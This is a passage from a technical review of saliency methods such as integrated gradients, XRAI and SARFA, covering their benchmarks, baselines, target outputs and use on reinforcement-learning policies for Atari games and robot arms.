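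Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, found a very different ranking when they measured information by the entropy of the image's brightness histogram, which ignores where the pixels are, instead of by compressed size. On brain scans, a random mask had the largest area under the softmax curve, 0.705, against 0.574 for XRAI. On chest X-rays, plain integrated gradients (0.711) and the random mask (0.683) both beat XRAI (0.610). By area under the accuracy curve, XRAI beat the other methods on the X-rays and came second on the brain scans, though with areas of only 0.055 and 0.033. Brima and Atemkeng advised caution with the softmax measure. The entropy measure may explain part of the reversal, since it doesn't penalise scattered pixels, but medical scans also differ from photographs in many ways.

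The original measure can also produce an erratic curve where too few pictures share an information level. *IDGI* (2023), which introduces a way to reduce noise in integrated gradients, found that this happens because the restored pictures cluster at certain compressed sizes. It proposes replacing compressed size with visual similarity to the original picture, which spreads the pictures more evenly.

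Deletion tests instead remove the highest-ranked pixels first and record how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Hartley and colleagues ran one on four image collections with two classifiers each. XRAI beat Grad-CAM in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, a more convincing lead than it had in 2019. But guided backpropagation, a gradient method that scores single pixels, beat every region method in all eight. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the area under the deletion curve was 0.074 for guided backpropagation and 0.137 for XRAI (lower is better).

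Region maps score better on the curves that use compressed size, and pixel maps score better on the deletion test. Neither result settles which kind of map is more faithful. Deletion produces images unlike the training images, so Hartley and colleagues also retrained the classifier after each round of removals. Guided backpropagation then did worse than all the region methods they tested, on both image collections. They left XRAI out of this test because computing its maps for whole training sets would have taken too long.

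Hartley and colleagues tested how much of a region method's success comes from the segments alone. They used their own method, SWAG, which averages guided backpropagation scores over small segments. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SWAG's deletion score was 0.119 (lower is better). Averaging random noise over the same segments raised the score to 0.210, so the pixel scores clearly contributed something. But ordinary gradients gave 0.190, no better than the 0.188 from an edge detector. The 2019 evaluation of XRAI reports no equivalent control with random scores, though adding one would take little effort.

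Hartley and colleagues mainly criticise XRAI for segmenting the image without using the network. Using six scales and widening the borders makes the result less dependent on one segmentation, but colour boundaries may still not match the boundaries of what the network uses. When they built SWAG's segments from gradients instead of colours, its deletion score on the same test improved from 0.119 to 0.095.

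Smoothing can also raise a fidelity score without any segments. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under a deletion curve from the area under an insertion curve, so higher is better. On a ResNet-50 classifier, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.374 to 0.407 after FORGrad, a repair that filters fine detail out of gradient maps. Some of the detail in integrated gradients may therefore be noise, as Kapishnikov and colleagues suspected. However, in an example with a dog, rankings from Grad-CAM++ and from RISE, which masks random parts of the image, had a circular shape that the paper attributes to smoothing.

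### Other images, other rankings

XRAI's strongest later result also concerns localisation. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on a skin-lesion classifier, using 500 images with outlined lesions. The score measures the overlap between map and lesion across 19 cut-off levels. XRAI scored 0.184, LIME (which also uses segments) 0.141, Grad-CAM 0.115 and integrated gradients with a black baseline 0.061. XRAI's lead was smaller on smaller lesions. On the smallest third, it scored 0.106, compared with 0.096 for integrated gradients with a blurred baseline.

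Overlap with a lesion shows that a map finds the lesion. If the classifier relies on something beside the lesion, such as a ruler a doctor placed in the picture, a correct map would score badly. There are also better tools for finding objects. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight saliency methods on medical classifiers, and all did worse than networks trained specifically for localisation.

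Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* recommends XRAI for natural, higher-contrast photographs with several objects, and advises against it for low-contrast images such as X-rays and for very wide or tall images. *A benchmark analysis of saliency-based explainable deep learning methods* (Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues, 2025) applied ten methods to a classifier of radio galaxies, which appear as bright shapes against a dark sky. The researchers preferred Grad-CAM and two related methods to XRAI, but their evidence is thin because they judged six example images by eye and reported no scores for the maps.

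Benchmark rankings also vary with the type of image for methods that don't use segments. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods, not including XRAI, on photographs and medical images. They classed performance information curves as a measure of localisation, separate from fidelity. For a ResNet-50 classifier, Grad-CAM's average rank worsened from 2.67 on ImageNet to 7.78 on CT scans. Atari frames, with their flat colours and tiny moving objects, differ from photographs at least as much as CT scans do, so XRAI's rank on ImageNet is weak evidence of how it would rank on Atari frames.

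## Which output of the policy is being explained, and at what scale?

Anyone who applies integrated gradients or XRAI to a policy has to choose which number to explain, because a policy has no default target. For a photograph classifier, the obvious target is the score of the label it chose, and Kapishnikov and colleagues used that label's probability for XRAI. If the policy's input spans several frames, the user also has to decide how to combine the attribution scores across frames.

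### Candidate targets

An action's logit is the closest counterpart to a class score, but an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For instance, if two actors are identical except that one adds 5 to all its logits whenever the score display is bright, they behave identically but can have different maps for the same logit. The action probabilities do determine the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities.

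Explaining an action's probability also removes the shared amount. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the scores for all the actions add up to zero at every pixel. The drawback is that the probability saturates, so the gradient at the frame itself is close to zero for an action with a probability of 0.999.

The state value is the right output to explain when the question is how highly the critic rates a situation. It can't explain a move, because an actor-critic agent doesn't use the critic's output to choose actions after training.

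Agents with continuous controls, such as steering, output amounts instead of choices. The actor usually outputs the mean of a distribution for each control, and that mean can be the target. Its attributions have the units of the control, and their signs have a physical meaning, such as left or right. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains the policy of a small driving robot with one command for each wheel. It sums the absolute DeepLIFT scores over the colour channels and both wheels. A pixel that speeds up both wheels by 0.1 therefore gets the same score as a pixel that speeds up one by 0.1 and slows the other by 0.1, although the first drives the robot forward and the second turns it. This matters little for the paper's purpose, which is to find the parts of the image that training should leave undisturbed. To explain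 a turn, the target could be the difference between the two wheel commands.

### When the choice rests on 0.3

Q-values need the most care, because each one combines the value of the situation with the value of the action. Suppose a Breakout agent has Q(left) = 20.0 and Q(right) = 20.3 on some frame, and both are 2.0 for the baseline. The agent moves right. By completeness, the integrated gradients for Q(right) add up to 18.3, but the gap that decided the move is only 0.3. The scores might divide up like this:

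| Region | Q(right) | Q(left) | Q(right) − Q(left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Ball | 5.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Paddle | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Total | 18.3 | 18.0 | 0.3 |

The bricks receive two thirds of the attribution in the map for Q(right) because they add to the expected score whichever way the paddle moves, but they don't affect the choice of action. The paddle barely shows on that map, even though its position is a substantial reason to go left.

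Because integrated gradients is linear, the last column is also its map for the target Q(right) − Q(left). An investigator who has the maps for Q(right) and Q(left) can subtract the second from the first, provided they share a baseline and nobody has rescaled the scores or taken absolute values. XRAI's rankings can't be subtracted this way because its greedy search is not linear, so XRAI has to be run on the pixel scores for the difference.

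Attributions also need to be more accurate when the gap is small. An error of 5% in the total for Q(right) is about 0.9, three times the gap. Subtracting one map from the other cancels the errors they share but leaves the rest, so the completeness check should use the difference between the Q-values rather than each Q-value separately.

The difference map explains how the gap between the two actions changed from the baseline, not the gap itself. If the agent already preferred right by 0.5 on the baseline image, the map would add up to −0.2, even though the agent chose right on the real frame.

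With six actions, the chosen action can be compared with any of the other five. The runner-up is usually the natural choice. Comparing the chosen action with the average of the rest can be misleading when some of them are terrible, because the map will then mostly show why the agent avoided those.

### Specificity and relevance

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different solution to the same problem, a perturbation method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). The paper introduces it with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so methods that measure the change in state value or in the bishop move's Q-value highlight it. These methods lack what the paper calls specificity, which requires that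 a piece score highly only if removing it hurts the chosen move more than the others.

Puri and colleagues illustrated their second property, relevance, with a black pawn on c6. Removing the pawn makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive, but doesn't affect the value of the move to b6. A method that measures the change in the whole set of action probabilities highlights the pawn, although they argued that it shouldn't.

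SARFA turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when a feature is perturbed:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here â is the chosen action, s is the original state and s′ is the perturbed one. In the Breakout example, the probability P of moving right is 0.574. Blurring some bricks might lower both Q-values by 5, which leaves P unchanged and gives Δp = 0. Blurring the ball might lower only Q(right), by 0.6, which gives Δp = 0.149. Ranking by the raw change in Q(right) would put the bricks far above the ball.

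For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the remaining Q-values, and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between the perturbed and original shares. D is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

K = 1 / (1 + D) and S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

With only two actions, the remaining share is always 1, so D is zero and relevance plays no role.

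Whether relevance is desirable depends on the question. Suppose an agent can go right, go left or stay, with Q-values of 20.3, 20.0 and 20.0, and there is an obstacle on the left. Blurring the obstacle raises Q(left) to 22.0 and leaves the other Q-values unchanged. The obstacle is a good answer to "why right and not left?", and a difference map can credit it. SARFA lowers the obstacle's score because of the same effect, though only slightly here, from 0.42 to 0.39, since K is 0.75.

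SARFA's scores also depend on the units of reward. If all rewards were ten times larger, an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would play the same way, but the ball's Δp would rise from 0.149 to 0.905. The values in an integrated gradients map of the difference would be ten times larger, but their ranking would stay the same.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on chess. Forty players tried fifteen puzzles and solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25% with maps of the raw change in Q-value. The paper's text describes the last kind as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own figures. SARFA's maps also best matched the pieces that three strong players had marked as important in 100 puzzles. Both tests measure whether a map highlights what a good player would consider, which may differ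 from what the program used. Puri and colleagues gave only example maps for Atari.

### A test on Pac-Man

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared SARFA, integrated gradients and three other methods on policies without asking people to judge the maps. They scored each object in the frame, such as a piece of food, for every action and assigned it to the action with the highest score. They then predicted the agent's next move by taking a vote over the actions assigned to nearby objects. Comparing one object's scores across actions removes the part of the Q-values that all actions share, much as subtraction does.

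They counted votes in two ways, one with a distance limit and one that gave closer objects more weight, and tested both on five combinations of game and agent. Integrated gradients predicted fewer moves than occlusion, which blanks out one object at a time, in all ten comparisons. The gap was widest on a version of Pac-Man whose input was a set of grids marking the position of each kind of object. Occlusion predicted 66% and 68% of moves there under the two counting methods, while integrated gradients predicted 30% and 29%, little better than guessing among four directions. The gap was much smaller on Breakout, where occlusion predicted 46% and 33% of moves and integrated gradients predicted 38% and 27%.

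Chen and colleagues suspected that the integration path was the problem. Halfway between an empty grid and a real one, every ghost is half present, which never happens in the game. They used 50 steps and an all-zero baseline throughout, so a better baseline might have helped. The score also depends on their voting rule, which assumes that nearby objects decide the move, so a map could describe the network correctly and still score badly if the agent plans further ahead.

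Occlusion also beat SARFA in eight of the ten comparisons. Chen and colleagues applied occlusion to softmax outputs, so it measured roughly SARFA's Δp without the relevance factor K. On the chess puzzles, Puri and colleagues found that combining Δp and K worked better than using either alone. In Pac-Man, Chen and colleagues noticed that SARFA assigned nearby food to the wrong directions when little food was left. They thought K might be dominating the score, but couldn't explain why.

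The same experiments provide some of the little direct evidence on whether to explain outputs before or after the softmax. The main text reports uniformly better scores after the softmax, but the appendix describes the two as comparable for the gradient methods on the grid version of Pac-Man.

### Stacked frames and memory

Merging the scores for a stack of frames into a single picture can hide motion. Take a network that detects movement at one pixel by computing 0.8 × (latest brightness − oldest brightness). With a black baseline, its scores are:

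| At this pixel | Oldest frame | Latest frame | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bright object stayed | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| A bright object arrived | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A bright object left | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The plain sum across frames preserves completeness, but it gives a stationary object the same score as a pixel the network ignores. Summing absolute values gives the stationary object the highest score, although the network's output for it is zero. Showing only the latest frame's scores hides the object that left.

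Standard software can merge the frames without warning. PAIR's library returns scores in the same shape as the input, but its two display functions sum them across channels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. That is sensible for red, green and blue, but if the four channels are four frames, it is safer to draw four maps with a common colour scale.

An attribution map leaves out even more when the agent has memory. Many agents contain a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next. Suppose a logit is 2.0 for the current frame and 1.7 for a black frame with the same memory. A map of the current frame divides only the 0.3 difference among its pixels. The other 1.7 includes everything the agent remembers about the ball's earlier path, and no pixel gets credit for it.

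One can score the memory as an extra input, but this doesn't show which earlier frames mattered. Tracing the gradients back through earlier steps does, but it takes much more computation and produces a separate map for every step. A simpler check is to freeze the memory at its average value and see whether the agent still performs its task. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) used this check in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They chose the average over zero because zeros could themselves be unusual inputs.

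### The robot arms

In one of the fullest documented uses of integrated gradients on a policy, Dai and colleagues trained simulated Fetch and Jaco robot arms to reach a target. The agents received colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and used an actor-critic network with an LSTM. Some also received readings of their own joints (proprioceptive inputs). Some trained with domain randomisation, a common way to prepare robots for the real world, in which the simulator kept changing the colours and textures of everything except the target. Researchers have also applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer of an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game.

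The Fetch arm moves along three axes and has five options for each, so its policy has fifteen logits. The paper's formula for integrated gradients has a single output, F, but doesn't specify which logit F is. For Grad-CAM, Dai and colleagues drew a separate map for each axis and found the maps hard to interpret. For occlusion, they avoided choosing a target by measuring the distance between the full logit vectors before and after masking, much as Greydanus and colleagues had done.

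Integrated gradients produced better maps with an average frame as the baseline than with a black one. The rest of the study still used only occlusion, but this preference was based on judging the maps by eye, so it is weak evidence about which method is more faithful.

Dai and colleagues' occlusion maps did not match their agents' behaviour well. They placed a red cube beside the red spherical target. Among Jaco arms trained without randomisation, the map highlighted the cube strongly for the agent with only camera input and hardly at all for the agent that also had joint readings. Yet success fell from 99.5% to 27% for the first kind of agent and to 26% for the second. Among Fetch arms trained with randomisation, the map highlighted the cube for the agent with joint readings, whose success fell by about 3 percentage points, but not for the camera-only agent, whose success fell by 7.

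Making the arm invisible was more informative. Success dropped to almost nothing for every kind of agent except the Jaco arm with both randomisation and joint readings. That agent still reached the target 92% of the time, so it didn't need to see itself. Dai and colleagues pointed out that the other agents' failures are harder to interpret, because an image without the arm is also unfamiliar.

### XRAI on a small frame

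XRAI's settings for photographs could hide small objects in an 84 by 84 game frame. A 2 by 2 ball covers only four pixels, below XRAI's minimum of 20 for a segment. Whether the software drops the ball's segment or merges it into a neighbour, XRAI can't rank the ball separately from its background. Twenty is also the default minimum in scikit-image's segmentation function, according to a copy of the source code hosted by Farmonaut. The function smooths the image before segmenting it, which blurs a tiny ball into its surroundings.

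Lowering the minimum would not be enough, because XRAI also widens each segment by 5 pixels. The ball's four-pixel segment would grow to between about 100 and 144 pixels, depending on how the widening treats corners. If the ball's pixels score 0.1 each and the surrounding pixels score zero, widening lowers the segment's average from 0.1 to 0.004 or less. A large region with a weak but even score of 0.005 would rank above the ball. In a game like Pong, the widened segment could also include part of the paddle just as the ball reaches it, which is when an investigator would most like to tell them apart.

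All this is inferred from the published settings, not measured on a game, and the defaults in PAIR's code may differ from those in the paper. Enlarging the frame to 224 by 224 before segmenting it would make the ball cover about 28 pixels, just above the minimum, and shrink the widening to about 2 pixels of the original frame. An investigator should therefore draw the segments over a few frames before trusting any ranking.

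In a frame stack, the ball is in a different place in each frame. Segments drawn on the latest frame cover only the ball's current position, so any attribution at its earlier positions goes to the background. Segmenting each frame separately avoids this.

For many games, it may be simpler to skip automatic segmentation and sum the integrated gradients inside known objects. Chen and colleagues located the objects in two of their Atari games by template matching, which searches the frame for copies of a small reference picture. This works for a four-pixel ball and keeps the ball separate from the paddle. But the investigator has to know which objects could matter. A cue that nobody outlined is counted in the background total, so that total should be reported too.

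## How much do the baseline and the path decide the map?

### Pixels that can only score zero

Summing integrated gradients inside an object's outline works only if the pixels there can have nonzero integrated gradients. A pixel's integrated gradient is the difference between its values in the frame and the baseline, multiplied by its average gradient along the path. If the two values are the same, the integrated gradient is zero, however strongly the network responds to that pixel.

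The 2019 paper on XRAI by Kapishnikov and colleagues illustrates this with a photograph of a black beetle. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gave the centre of the beetle no credit and highlighted bright background pixels instead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that the method gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline's colour. This is partly intended, since a missing feature shouldn't get credit, but it becomes a problem when the baseline's value carries information. In the paper's medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zeros it gets no credit for the model's prediction of danger.

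Dark objects in games have the same problem. Suppose an agent in a platform game jumps when the patch of ground ahead is black, because black means a pit:

jump logit = 3 − 3 × P

P is the brightness of the patch. At a pit, P is 0 and the logit is 3. An all-black baseline gives the same values, so the patch scores zero and the map is blank, even though the pit makes the agent jump. On solid ground, P is 1 and the logit is 0, so the patch scores −3 and the map marks the ground that keeps the agent from jumping.

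In Breakout, a tunnel through the bricks is a strip of black background. With a black baseline, the tunnel's pixels get zero attribution even if the agent is aiming for it, and only the remaining bricks can get any.

### What each baseline treats as absence

| Baseline | What it treats as absence | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Darkness | Favours bright pixels |
| White | Brightness | Favours dark pixels |
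| Black and white, averaged | Both extremes | Mid-grey pixels can cancel out |
| Random noise | Lack of structure | Adds speckle that changes from run to run |
| Blurred frame | Lack of fine detail | Favours edges and small objects |
| Average frame | The usual scene | Static scenery scores zero |
| Many real frames, averaged | Whatever other frames contain | Needs many samples |

Averaging attributions over black and white baselines removes the blind spot for black pixels but can create one for grey pixels. A grey pixel is brighter than black but darker than white, so its differences from the two baselines have opposite signs and its attributions can cancel. In a linear network, a pixel with brightness x (0 for black, 1 for white) and weight w gets an attribution of wx with the black baseline and w(x − 1) with the white one. The average is w(x − ½), the same as with a mid-grey baseline,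 so a mid-grey pixel gets zero. In a deep network, the gradients differ between the two paths, so the cancellation is usually only partial.

A random-noise baseline is not blind to any one colour, but it can add its own patterns to the map. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) found that a random baseline highlighted spurious spots outside a starfish in a photograph. Averaging over several random baselines helps but takes more computation.

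With a lightly blurred baseline, a pixel deep inside a large flat area hardly changes, so it scores close to zero, while a tiny ball almost vanishes and can get nearly full credit. Blurring can also mislead a policy. Some of Dai and colleagues' robot-arm agents mistook a blurred spot for the target they were reaching for, so the team averaged frames from many test runs and used the average both to mask parts of the image and as the baseline for integrated gradients.

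With an average frame as the baseline, scenery that never changes gets no attribution, which is often convenient. But empty places can get attribution, because they can still differ from the average. If a white paddle covers a spot on a black background in 30% of frames, the average brightness there is 0.3. The spot then differs from the baseline by 0.7 when the paddle is there and by −0.3 when it isn't.

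Dai and colleagues judged by eye that the average frame was a better baseline than black, and Sturmfels and colleagues show why judging by eye is risky. They trained a network on handwritten digits with a corner patch whose brightness revealed the correct answer, and the network relied on that patch. An edge detector drew the digit neatly, while a map using training images as baselines highlighted the patch.

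Tests don't show that one baseline is clearly best either. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise beat most others, but the blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. When they removed a box around the map's centre of mass, the maps from every baseline did only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs.

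Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, measured how well maps from classifiers matched human-drawn outlines. On ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with black and white baselines, and 0.689 with two random baselines. On retina scans the order reversed, and the same baselines scored 0.833, 0.824 and 0.791. A ranking of baselines on photographs is therefore weak evidence for how they would rank on game frames.

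### A policy has no neutral baseline

*Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, describes a baseline as an image for which the classifier's prediction is close to zero, and notes that a black image often qualifies. A classifier with 1,000 labels can give almost no probability to "goldfinch" on a black image, but a policy with four actions must give at least one action a probability of 0.25 or more on any image, even a black one.

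Suppose an agent moves right with probability 0.62 on the real frame and 0.55 on a black one. By completeness, the attributions computed with a black baseline sum to 0.07, and the other 0.55 is not attributed to any pixel. If the probability on a white frame is 0.10, the attributions with a white baseline sum to 0.52. Anyone who publishes such a map should therefore also report the target's value on the baseline.

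Particle physics has a similar problem, because zero can be a meaningful angle. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a baseline to come from the data distribution and make physical sense. A comparable baseline for a game is the same frame with one object painted out. Every other pixel then equals the baseline and scores zero, so the map shows only that object's contribution.

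Another approach defines neutrality by the network's output. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) proposed a baseline on which the outputs have maximum entropy, meaning that the network favours no class. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) works without a chosen baseline image. It starts from the real image and plots a route from the network's current probabilities to equal ones. It then changes the image in small steps so that the output roughly follows that route, and adds up the gradients of the target's logit along the way. For a policy, the endpoint could be equal probabilities for all actions, or a tie between two actions, which would suit the question "why right and not left?"

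But equal probabilities don't mean that the frame is empty, because an agent may be undecided when it sees an obstacle straight ahead. Martino and Tschiatschek found that a simplified version of their method could even out a classifier's probabilities considerably while the image still looked much like the original. They added smoothing penalties to make the changes more coherent. The method may still stop before the probabilities are equal, and the scores then add up to the difference between the model's output for the original image and its output for the image where the method stopped. They tested the method only on image classifiers.

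### Noise along the straight line

Changing the baseline doesn't fix the noise that integrated gradients accumulates along the path to the image. Intermediate images, such as a frame at 20% brightness or one with a half-transparent ball, are unlike anything in the training data, yet they can dominate the attributions. In the examples that Sturmfels and colleagues plotted, the classifier's output rose early on the path and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from very dim images.

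In the 2021 paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues traced much of the speckle to the direction of the gradients. At each point on the line, the gradient has one part along the line and another across it. The part across the line doesn't affect the total, because its contributions to the pixel scores cancel out. But it still gives individual pixels positive or negative scores, including pixels unrelated to the output. The full gradient was about an order of magnitude larger than the part along the line. The noise didn't average out over the path, because gradients at different points tended to be similar.

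### Guided Integrated Gradients

Guided Integrated Gradients, the method that paper introduces, chooses a path for each image and network:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final brightness, select the 10% with the smallest gradients in absolute value.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final brightness, and credit each with its gradient times the distance it moved.
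4. Recompute the gradients and repeat until the image is complete.

Pixels with large gradients change only after most of the image has reached its final values. The scores still satisfy completeness. Users can keep the path from moving too far from the straight line by dividing that line at evenly spaced points, called anchors, and running the procedure between each consecutive pair.

Moving pixels while their gradients are small reduces noise, but it can also hide real effects. For example, suppose F = x₁ × x₂ + 0.1 × x₁ and both features go from 0 to 1. At the start, the gradient is 0.1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂ moves first. Its gradient stays at 0 because x₁ is still 0, so it gets no credit. Then x₁ moves and gets the full 1.1. Yet setting x₂ back to 0 would cut the output from 1.1 to 0.1. Ordinary integrated gradients gives 0.6 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂.

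On three ImageNet classifiers, Guided Integrated Gradients without anchors raised the match with human outlines from 0.629–0.669 to 0.705–0.712. On retina scans, the match fell from 0.833 to 0.619, below the 0.643 of an edge detector, but rose to 0.863 with 20 anchors. Each step of the method depends on the one before, so the steps for one frame must run in sequence, though many frames can be processed in parallel.

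Later results for Guided Integrated Gradients are mixed. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. On ImageNet, Guided Integrated Gradients scored higher than the straight-line path with all three classifiers, for example 0.251 against 0.159 with ResNet-18. On photographs of cats and dogs, it scored lower than the straight-line path with two of the three.

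### Blur Integrated Gradients

Xu and colleagues replaced the straight line with a path from a heavily blurred copy of the image to the sharp one. Each step adds to a pixel's score its gradient times its change in brightness. Blurring has a theoretical advantage over fading to noise because it never creates a new local peak or dip in brightness. Fading to black doesn't create any either, but it can deepen existing dips.

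This path also separates detail by size. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a classifier's evidence for a steel arch bridge appeared while the image was still fairly blurred, but its evidence for a Maltese dog appeared only near the end, when the image was nearly sharp. On a game frame, separating detail this way could distinguish a policy's response to a tiny ball from its response to a wall of bricks.

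Blur Integrated Gradients removes the need to choose a baseline image, but users still have to choose the maximum blur. A completely blurred frame is close to a uniform image of its average colour, and a policy given that image will still score some action highest. The method also has its own bias. Xu and colleagues found that it emphasised shape where integrated gradients emphasised colour, and Kim and colleagues observed that it tends to trace the outlines of objects.

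Martino and Tschiatschek's comparison includes most of these methods. These are their results for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.226 | 0.232 |
| Expected gradients | 0.482 | 0.205 | 0.165 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
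| Geodesic integrated gradients | 0.527 | 0.159 | 5,430 |
| FRInGe | 0.581 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.582 | 0.144 | 0.147 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.621 | 0.128 | 0.163 |

Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of small random changes to the image. Expected gradients uses real images as baselines and averages over them, while SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image. Geodesic integrated gradients uses Salek and Enguehard's curved path. It ranked pixels fairly well here, but its infidelity suggests that the sizes of its scores meant little.

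Blur Integrated Gradients did best on the insertion and deletion tests, but both replace pixels with blurred ones, which may favour a method that blurs. FRInGe did best on a separate test of whether the size of the scores matches the change in the classifier's confidence. SmoothGrad needs neither a baseline nor a path, yet it beat Guided Integrated Gradients on all three measures in the table.

Kim and colleagues' method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, breaks the difference between the baseline and the image into components and adds the largest first, so broad structure appears before fine detail. It took about 16% longer than integrated gradients and had the best combined score on ImageNet, 0.342 with ResNet-18 against 0.312 for Blur Integrated Gradients. It still needs a fixed baseline. Kim and colleagues caution that large components match meaningful structure in natural photographs but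 may not in other images. In Pong, the ball takes up very little of the frame, so it would tend to appear late.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) addresses the dependence on a single baseline with less computation than the expected gradients method needs, by treating baseline sampling as a way to weight points along the path.

### What region sums fix

XRAI mostly reduces the noise from the path, because errors of opposite sign cancel inside a segment. In the 2021 experiments, switching from the straight line to Guided Integrated Gradients with 40 anchors raised the area under the softmax information curve by 0.040 to 0.052 for pixel maps, but by only 0.016 to 0.023 for XRAI. Pooling within segments had probably already removed some of the same noise, although XRAI also had less room to improve.

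Sarpong and Commey list XRAI as inheriting both the path and the baseline of integrated gradients. On photographs, XRAI's results depended on the baseline even more than the pixel maps from integrated gradients did. On ImageNet, its match with human outlines ranged from 0.765 with a black baseline to 0.843 with two random baselines, a spread of 0.078, compared with 0.034 for integrated gradients. A black baseline lowers the scores of an entire dark object, and averaging over a segment can't undo that.

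XRAI's default pair of baselines, black and white, does give the pit in the platform game a nonzero score. The black patch scores 0 with the black baseline and 3 with the white one, an average of 1.5. But a grey patch with P = 0.5 scores −1.5 with the black baseline and 1.5 with the white one, so a segment made of such pixels gets a total of zero. Converting Atari frames to greyscale turns many coloured objects into shades of grey, so it is worth running XRAI again with an average frame as the baseline.

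## Can the map and the behaviour come apart?

A saliency map can change while the network's output stays the same, or stay almost the same while the output changes. Researchers have produced both failures on image classifiers, with XRAI as well as integrated gradients. There is much less evidence on policies.

### Shifting every pixel

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) test saliency maps by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network so that its outputs stay the same. A reliable map should then stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

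Only the first layer needs adjusting. A unit in that layer computes w·x + b, where x is the image, w the unit's weights and b its bias, a fixed number. If the shift is m, the new image is x + m. Changing the bias to b − w·m gives

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is the old value. Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the outputs and gradients match for every image.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a classifier of handwritten digits. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and its twin took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so its values ran from −1 to 0. The two networks' plain gradient maps were identical. Their integrated gradients maps differed when the baseline was all zeros, but matched when each network's baseline was filled with the lowest pixel value in its own data.

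The two-pixel linear network shows why. Its logit is 3 × A − 0.5 × B + 1, which is 1.15 when A is 0.2 and B is 0.9. Subtracting 1 from both pixels gives −0.8 and −0.1, and the adjusted bias is 3.5, so the logit is still 1.15. These are the integrated gradients:

| Network | Baseline | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| Shifted | 0 | −2.4 | 0.05 |
| Shifted | −1 | 0.6 | −0.45 |

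With a baseline of zeros, both scores change sign. Zero means black in the original network and white in the shifted one, so the baseline is a different image for each map.

The lowest-value baseline also fails if the shift varies from pixel to pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every digit, the pattern appeared in the map with every integrated gradients baseline they tried. Suppose the shift in the two-pixel network subtracts 1 from B alone. The lowest value is then −1, and using it as the baseline for both pixels raises A's score from 0.6 to 3.6, although nothing about A has changed.

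Integrated gradients always passes if the baseline shifts by the same m as the image, because their difference and the gradients along the path stay the same. The test therefore mostly catches baselines that no longer represent what the investigator intended. This mistake is easy to make with a policy because code usually rescales the frames before passing them to the network. A baseline of zeros is mid-grey if brightness runs from −1 to 1, but it represents the average frame if the code subtracts that frame, a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. Creating the baseline as an ordinary picture and preprocessing it in the same way as the frames is safer.

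### Changes too small to see

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and changed the image. They tested plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with 100 steps on 512 ImageNet photographs that a classifier labelled correctly.

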